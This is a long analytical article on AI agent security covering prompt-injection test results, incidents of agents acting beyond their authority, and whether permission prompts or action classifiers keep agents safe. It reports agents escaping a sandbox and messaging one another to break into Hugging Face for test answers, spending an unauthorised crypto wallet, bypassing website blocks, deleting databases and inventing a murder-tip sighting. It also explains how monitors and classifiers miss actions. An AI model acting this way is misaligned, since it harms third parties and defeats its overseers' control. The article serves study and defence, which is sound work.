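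Going by OpenAI's figures, its models appear to resist direct attacks, which arrive in the chat itself, much better than indirect ones. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes this pattern for GPT-5.6. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect, or failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. The tests may differ in difficulty, so the gap is only a rough guide, but the indirect failure rate is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' documents.

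Companies also scan incoming content for attempts to hijack the agent. One tool for this is a probe, usually a small classifier that uses a model's internal numerical values as it processes text to estimate whether the text is such an attempt. Claude Code uses a probe to check web pages, files and tool results, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the probe detects a likely injection, the software places a warning ahead of the suspicious content in the model's input.

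Blocking every page that a probe flags can keep an agent from reading many harmless pages. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten pages in 100,000 are hostile, and that a probe catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,000 harmless pages, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. A warning lets the agent keep reading, but it is more text in the input, and the model may give it too little weight.

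### The test in which no attack succeeded

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex ten times on each of 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. In real use, a successful attack could have led to leaked sensitive data, financial fraud or stolen login details. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results in August.

The Claude models ran in auto mode, which replaces permission prompts with a classifier that reviews proposed actions. Codex has a similar setting called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs also tested both products with these checks off.

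| Agent and setting | Attack success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Claude models, checks off | 0.09% on average | about 2 of 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The counts follow from the published percentages, and the count for Claude with checks off assumes that the average covers the same three models. If it does, attacks almost never worked on Claude even without auto mode, so the test is good evidence that these models resisted these attacks, but it can't show how much protection auto mode adds. Auto-review had a much clearer effect, cutting successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds.

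Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results. This could have biased the comparison in either direction. Attacks built on one Claude model might transfer better to other Claude models than to OpenAI's, which would make the zero more impressive. But Anthropic might also have trained its newer models against the weaknesses these attacks exploited. The attacks were not adaptive attacks on auto mode, because the testers did not revise them after seeing what it blocked.

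Both agents used the same browser connection, built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. Anthropic also acknowledged that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the article appeared, which could change the results. Anthropic chose what to commission and had a product to promote, though the fact that it paid for the test doesn't make the results wrong.

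### What zero in 720 can prove

A true success rate above zero can easily produce no successes in a limited test. Suppose that each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$. The chance of no successes in $n$ attempts is $(1-q)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives a conventional upper limit for $q$:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 720 attempts the limit is about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario may not be independent. If a scenario gave the same result on every run, Trajectory Labs would in effect have made only 72 attempts, and the limit would be about 4%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, and it applies only to attacks similar to those in the test.

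Small rates still matter if an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is:

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the success rate is 0.4%, that chance rises to 98%. Sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing, so an attack can be worthwhile even when each email is very unlikely to work.

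However, the formula overstates how much repeated attempts help when some targets are much harder than others. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, whereas independent attempts would have reached 79% by the eighth. With safeguards, the rate was 57.1% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

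The likely explanation is that some attacks worked almost at once and others hardly ever did. An attacker gains little by repeating a method that rarely works, but one who can switch methods will look for those that work nearly every time. An average over a fixed set of scenarios is therefore a poor guide to how well such an attacker would do.

### Attackers who revise their attacks

Researchers had already learned that fixed tests can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had published attack success rates near zero. When they tailored their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Carlini later contributed to Anthropic's article on auto mode, so the company presumably knew about this problem.

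A study from autumn 2026 suggests developers can be misled in a similar way when they train a model. Zorz reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

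The researchers retrained the model on each collection and then tested it against three kinds of attack that were not in its training. The version trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst result, attackers hijacked 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. The sample was small and the cases were deliberately hard, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

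The team thinks this happens because an attack tool tends to find one trick that works and then reword it thousands of times. They therefore built PIPETTE, a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept revising their text for about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 hard cases. The training did not hurt Qwen3-4B's performance on ordinary tasks, and the model completed slightly more of them than before (65% against 62%).

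The same problem could affect the Trajectory Labs result. If its 72 scenarios were variations on, say, ten basic techniques, and each technique worked either every time or never, the upper limit on the success rate of a similar technique would rise from 4% to about 26%.

Weeks after Anthropic announced its figure of zero, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first treated it as a prompt injection, then accepted a reader's point that the model had not followed planted instructions in the classic sense. Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios, so his result doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs figures, but it shows how little those figures can guarantee about attacks invented later.

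*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, also found much higher rates. It inserts attacks based on the company's own threat research into long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. They succeeded far more often against weaker models, at 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 91.4% for Grok 4.5.

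Claude Opus 5 also scored 10.0%, roughly a hundred times the average for Claude models without checks in the Trajectory Labs test. The two tests used different reasoning settings, tasks and attacks, so neither number is a general success rate for attacks on Opus 5. PromptArmor also has a commercial reason to publish successful attacks, as Anthropic does to publish successful defences.

### Whether the problem is nearly solved

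In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 described the model as the company's most robust yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of such documents, headed part of his review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, "Prompt Injection Is Approaching Solved". He reported that attacks on the model in a browser succeeded 2.64% of the time, and that auto mode cut this to zero.

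Mowshowitz also noticed that 21 of the 29 successful browser attacks had worked on a fallback model instead of Fable 5.1. In the coding tests, every successful attack did. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's software can pass it to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. Mowshowitz therefore blames much of the remaining risk on a design choice that Anthropic could change, for example by letting blocked requests fail or sending them to a more robust model.

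He thinks people can in practice assume their agents won't fall for prompt injection, but warns that this could change at any time. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, went further and wrote that the company should have called its August article "defeating the lethal trifecta".

Willison would love to believe this but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a software package whose documentation recommends a malicious but ordinary-looking setup step, because an agent that followed it would be doing what a careful programmer might do. He considers stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade, so even a very low attack success rate would not satisfy him.

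The Opus 4.6 results and Rehberger's attack both suggest that at least some of the remaining failures are systematic, meaning that particular methods work reliably. An attacker who finds one of these methods can use it against everyone with the same model and settings. If failures were random, an attacker with a 1% success rate would need about 100 tries for each victim and might well be noticed. Defenders can also protect every user from a systematic failure with one repair, but only after somebody has discovered the attack.

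Mowshowitz and Willison may also be thinking of different users. Mowshowitz's advice seems reasonable for someone whose agent reads mainstream websites, where competent attacks may be rare. But if a company's agent opens every email from the public, anyone can send it an attack. If it receives 1,000 hostile emails in a year, a defence that stops 99% of them lets ten through, and one that stops 99.9% still lets one through. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on what the agent can do once an attacker controls it.

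## How agents cause harm without an attacker

An agent can misuse its permissions even when nobody is trying to hijack it. These failures differ in how the harmful action relates to the agent's task. A mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder, does nothing to advance the task. Overreach helps complete the task, but through an action nobody authorised. Gaming means passing a test or hitting a target without doing the work it is meant to measure. Some incidents involve more than one of these failures.

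These kinds of harm need different remedies. A backup can reverse a deletion, but it doesn't help a stranger whose computer system an overreaching agent has entered.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent wiped his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him that he could not recover the data, although he later did. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

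The deletion did not help Lemkin's project, so it was mainly a mistake, although the agent also broke an explicit instruction. Programmers have kept test data separate from live data for decades. If this project had done so, the same command would have destroyed only test data.

Newer models still have this problem. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes reports from several developers that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files and entire databases. OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. The entry is an AI-generated summary and gives no rate, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it concerns a model that customers were already using.

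### Actions that nobody authorised

An agent can overreach while carrying out a harmless request. In August 2026 Australia's ABC News reported on a Melbourne man who had asked his OpenClaw agent to book a popular early-morning gym class. CybersecAsia's *First autonomous agentic attack documented in Australia* (2026) says that the agent examined how the booking system worked and exploited its weaknesses. The agent reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, noted that the agent also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The damage was small, but it affected someone who had never agreed to use an agent.

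OpenAI has published more serious cases from its own research. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it to complete a task. The model's written reasoning included the question of permission, followed by an argument that anyone could steal the funds because the access details were public, and that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

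In another case, a government website blocked an agent's request for hospital data. The agent got around the block and downloaded 24 years of records, though its reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. Stating the relevant rule more clearly might not have helped, because it was already in the model's own text. A second model that graded the agent's answers marked some of them correct. A developer who trains on such scores rewards the agent for breaking in.

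In the best-known case of overreach, an OpenAI model researching healthcare costs got into restricted parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The portal gives the public anonymous access to health statistics, but the government found that the agent had also opened non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

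OpenAI and the Australian government disagree about the rest. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its model had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Neither side had found evidence that the model accessed patient records. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the agent might have compromised three other government systems.

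The instructions behind these actions came from the agent's own user or developer, not from planted text, so defences against prompt injection would not have stopped any of them.

By mid-October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. Most happened in May or June. Agents may have behaved unusually badly in those months, or OpenAI may have searched those months more thoroughly after the Hugging Face incident in July. The 19 cases also can't be converted into a rate without knowing how many runs OpenAI searched and what share of the bad ones it found.

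### The test that spread to Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. In each of the test's 898 tasks, the agent gets a known flaw in real software and must turn it into a working attack. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report published in August.

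OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure the most its models could do, so it could choose suitable safeguards before releasing them. It therefore turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Each agent worked in a sandbox meant to contain it, with no direct internet access, and could install software only through a service that OpenAI hosted internally. Many agents used that service to leave messages for one another. They then escaped through security flaws in the service and entered Hugging Face with the help of login credentials that users had left exposed online.

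The agents were looking for the answers to the test. In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The incident was both gaming and overreach, since the agents broke into another company to cheat.

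Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

OpenAI's training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it, and received a reward. OpenAI later searched its records and found that this kind of cheating had become more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident.

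Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained administrator access to part of its network, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, and reported the attack to law enforcement. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

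Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The staff used an openly available model instead. OpenAI had switched off such filters for its agents, so for a while the filters hindered only Hugging Face.

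OpenAI stopped the test on 19 July and later shut down the research model. It has since begun running risky agents inside virtual machines with two independent layers of network limits. It has also extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation runs for its most advanced models. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

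OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the models were often explicit about their attempts to cheat, but it is easier to build an alarm that catches a known incident than a future one.

### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic had a similar problem that summer. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a hacking test environment connected to the internet, although the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

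The false briefing explains part of this. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic added that the models kept to the exercises they were given, never tried to hide what they did, and sometimes tried to stop.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less dramatic behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that the owner had put behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but this is hard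 for outsiders to check because it withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invented a sighting when it filled out a tip form about a murder. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Fortune reported that in July the tip went to the Philadelphia police's website on unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. A more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person.

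Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This is a system-level defence because it works whatever the model writes. It also makes the tests less realistic, since customers' agents use the live web.

### How long it took to notice and to tell

A laboratory cannot fully predict what a new model will do, but it has much more control over what it records, who receives an alert, and who can stop a run. The time it takes to discover an incident is therefore a more direct test of its security engineering than the incident itself.

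| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 24 September |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Philadelphia tip | July | Within about two months | 9 October |

The Hugging Face row looks the best, but its timeline starts late. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to ExploitGym, but they advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, closed the holes they knew of, and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a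 day.

The alarms worked at least twice before the break-in, but people did not respond to them well enough. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Even the alert of 19 July came from a later run, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, four days after the intrusion became public, when they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

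In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about two months to find the breach and almost four more weeks to report it. It did so in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox on 10 September (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Australian officials read the email the next day but did not tell the country's cyber security agency until 15 September or ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

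*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese criticised OpenAI for its delay. OpenAI replied that it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The victim of a security breach needs to know quickly which weakness was exploited, even if nobody can yet explain the intruder's behaviour.

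Earlier in the year, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and that employees had known for weeks. OpenAI said it had classed the episode as misalignment, and that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a traditional security incident (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). But the owner of a hijacked website needs the same warning however the developer classifies the incident.

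Long disclosure delays can also be a sign that a company has started to look for past cases. When OpenAI finds a case from June by searching old records, the case is already old when it is found, and a company that never searches would have no such delay to report. The case of 6 October, in which an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation, was public within ten days, which is an improvement, though only in one case.

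Outside scrutiny has been limited so far. OpenAI commissioned the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face incident, but Fortune (2026) reported that it asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warnings of May and June and the week before OpenAI noticed the break-in.

### Unreleased models and missing safeguards

Many of these cases are weak evidence about the agents that people can buy. An unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. In the test, the agents were instructed to build attacks, had unusually long to work, and ran without the usual safeguards, so the incident is a poor basis for judging Muse or Dots.

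OpenAI also says its production safeguards would have detected the activity. It says its classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, and Codex's Auto-review setting would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined. It also reports that in preliminary experiments, Codex's standard instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%.

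The first point is true, but it means only that the product would have refused the test. The second is more impressive, though OpenAI measured it after the event and on the same kind of task.

As with defences against prompt injection, the value of the third depends on how often agents try. Suppose, using invented figures, that a break-in takes five dangerous steps and that a reviewer has an independent 80% chance of blocking each one. A single attempt then succeeds with probability $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%, which is good protection against one agent. With 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 96%. Agents that share what they learn, as these did, would need fewer attempts. A reviewer that ends the whole run at the first flagged action would do much better than one that blocks the action but lets the agent try again.

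The objection is therefore a fairly strong defence of released products but a weak one of the laboratories. When a laboratory removes a model's safeguards, containment is the main protection left. OpenAI knew it was testing hacking ability, yet it gave many agents a shared credential for a service that could reach the outside world. Anthropic's partner ran hacking tests on a live connection that nobody had intended. Limiting credentials and checking network settings are standard security work, and both companies employ people who know how to do it.

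Some failures happened outside the laboratory. The gym-booking agent belonged to an ordinary user, and customers reported the deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol. These cases are better evidence about the products than the laboratory failures are, although they are less spectacular and less well documented.

### Whether better models trade mistakes for overreach

More capable agents seem to make fewer destructive mistakes. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of coding tests in which the testers had written the start of its response. The older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 40% to 48%.

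Overreach may not fall in the same way, because it takes skill. An agent overreaches if it meets an obstacle, finds an unauthorised way around it, and takes it. If these have probabilities $b$, $r$ and $w$, each conditional on the one before, then:

$$P(\text{overreach}) = b \times r \times w$$

A more capable agent meets fewer obstacles that it can't overcome legitimately, so $b$ falls, but it finds illicit ways around a larger share of the rest, so $r$ rises. Suppose, using invented figures, that a weak agent gets stuck on half its tasks, finds an illicit route in 1% of those cases, and takes it half the time. It overreaches on 0.25% of tasks. A stronger agent gets stuck on only 20% of tasks but finds an illicit route in 30% of those cases. If it also takes the route half the time, it overreaches on 3% of tasks, twelve times as often. To bring that back to 0.25%, its developer would have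 to cut $w$ from 50% to about 4%. ExploitGym resembled the stronger agent's case, because greater skill raises $r$ on an impossible task without lowering $b$.

The real evidence is mixed. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the illicit message board when they had harder tasks and more room to reason. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases graded by severity, includes 13 incidents from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, seven from its report on Opus 4.7, and one from its report on Opus 4.6. The apparent rise may only mean that Anthropic disclosed more each time, and METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld worse cases. The false murder tip, by contrast, came from one of Anthropic's smallest models.

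Training may matter more than capability. OpenAI's research model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had been trained for persistence, and it did far more of the damage. The two models differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that developers can influence $w$, and that they raise it when they reward an agent for finishing the job without noticing how it did so. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with pausing internal use of a model that had circumvented its restrictions, but complains that the industry has grown used to misaligned models and acts only when they cause a practical problem.

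Anthropic found through monitoring that Mythos Preview circumvented a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. In a heavily used product, that could still mean thousands of circumventions a day. Most would probably be trivial, but a person or an automated system would have to identify the few that were not.

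## Whether human approval keeps agents safe

The most common way to catch a harmful action, whether it comes from a mistake, overreach or a hijacked agent, is to ask the user first. After the model writes a tool call, the software shows it to the user in a permission prompt and runs it only if the user approves. Anthropic's documentation describes a manual mode in Claude Code that asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

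A permission prompt makes the software wait for the user's answer whatever the model writes, whereas an instruction to ask first works only if the model follows it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told her agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

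Prompts protect people only if the software asks, and if the person then reads the request, understands it and refuses it. If these steps have probabilities $a$, $r$, $u$ and $d$, each conditional on the ones before, the share of harmful actions that prompts stop is:

$$c = a \times r \times u \times d$$

Even if every step works 80% of the time, prompts stop only 41% of harmful actions.

### How people respond to prompts

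In August 2026 Anthropic published data on how people use Claude Code. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole jobs.

The 97% figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. Boredom can't explain that rate, because Auto-review is software.

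Better evidence comes from people who avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any program it can write in Python. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had the same rule. For these users $a$ is low, however carefully they read the prompts they still get.

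Experienced users give the agent more freedom, but they still pay attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from Anthropic's data that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (9% against 5%). Some of them had probably switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

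Approval fatigue is security researchers' term for the loss of attention to repeated requests. It happens partly because users have their own work to do while they supervise, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and found that 48% said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

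Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to help much. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. Among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% did, compared with 43% of the rest. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and see more approval prompts.

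### Requests that are hard to understand

A person can read an approval request in full without learning what the action will do. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative (some cases involved both).

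Automatic reviewers can have the same difficulty. In a test described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a tool that also replaced a source file with a comment. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, which the user had requested. The paper's remedy is to try the command in a sandbox and give the reviewer a short report of its effects. In a second test, the report showed a database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes because the command had also deleted three tables. A human reviewer could use such a report too.

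People do much better when the requests are few and in plain language. Yan asked 113 people with no software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. They blocked 79% of the agent's attempts to announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of its attempts to call the airport to confirm a flight. They seem to have judged the actions by their consequences, and some may simply have wanted the agent to make the call.

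Another group in Yan's study saw only the requests that a model referred to them for a decision. The model referred all seven overreaching actions, but people still approved them 46% of the time. Detecting an overreaching action therefore isn't enough to prevent it if the person asked to decide approves it.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence against permission prompts comes from a controlled study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding project created for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

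The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode's action classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals also reveal how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone. People caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so an inattentive person adds little as a second check.

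People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the late group may have contained more people who clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

If fatigue is the main cause, asking people for approval less often could make them safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, though it did not test people. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, with a dangerous one near the end. A person who sees all 100 refuses the dangerous one about 5% of the time. Suppose instead that a filter shows the person only the ten requests it rates riskiest, and that these include the dangerous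 one 90% of the time. If the person stays as alert as the testers were early on, the chance of refusing the dangerous request rises to about 15%.

With 1,053 testers, chance is unlikely to have shifted the 13.6% figure by more than about two percentage points. It is less certain that the figure applies to ordinary work. The testers had nothing at stake, and many may have assumed that a paid test could do no harm. A programmer with an employer's database open has more reason to read requests before approving them. Anthropic also designed the comparison and sells the product that came out ahead. Real users probably do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do several times better to match the classifier.

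### How an action classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains how the classifier in Claude Code works. The user's rules apply first, except for very broad ones. Actions that only read files, and most edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

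The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also leaves out the results of tool calls so that hostile text on a web page never reaches the classifier. But without those results, the classifier can't check whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123" found that job in a list or made it up.

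In the March design, a quick first pass blocked anything doubtful, which would have stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. A slower second pass reasoned about the flagged actions and cut that share to 0.4%, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as running downloaded code, sending sensitive data to outside services, mass-deleting cloud storage, and changing production systems (the live systems customers use). The user can lift many of these blocks, but only by giving specific permission. For example, permission to "force-push", which overwrites a project's shared history, must name the branch.

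When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries another way. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. The most contested requests therefore go to a human, who did worse than the classifier in the study, although a person who rarely sees a prompt may be more alert than one who has just clicked through 50.

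### What the classifier misses

In its March post, Anthropic also reported testing the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached while working for the company's staff. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to a force-push. Anthropic reported finding no change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without making the classifier worse overall.

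Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples. After Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. OpenAI's Auto-review missed about 10% of synthetic overreach cases, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites miss rates as high as 81% from outside tests of Anthropic's classifier, though those tests used deliberately ambiguous prompts.

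### From an option to the default

Classifiers quickly replaced permission prompts. Anthropic first offered auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview for Team customers. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the feature as a middle path between constant approvals and none. OpenAI released Auto-review in April. The coding tool Cursor later launched a reviewer also called Auto-review, and Gomes and McPeak gave the same reason for it, that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

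On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's main individual and Team plans. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, which extended it well beyond programmers. By November, it was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, except for organisations that handle American health records under special settings. Users can still choose to approve each action themselves.

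### Whether beating an inattentive person is enough

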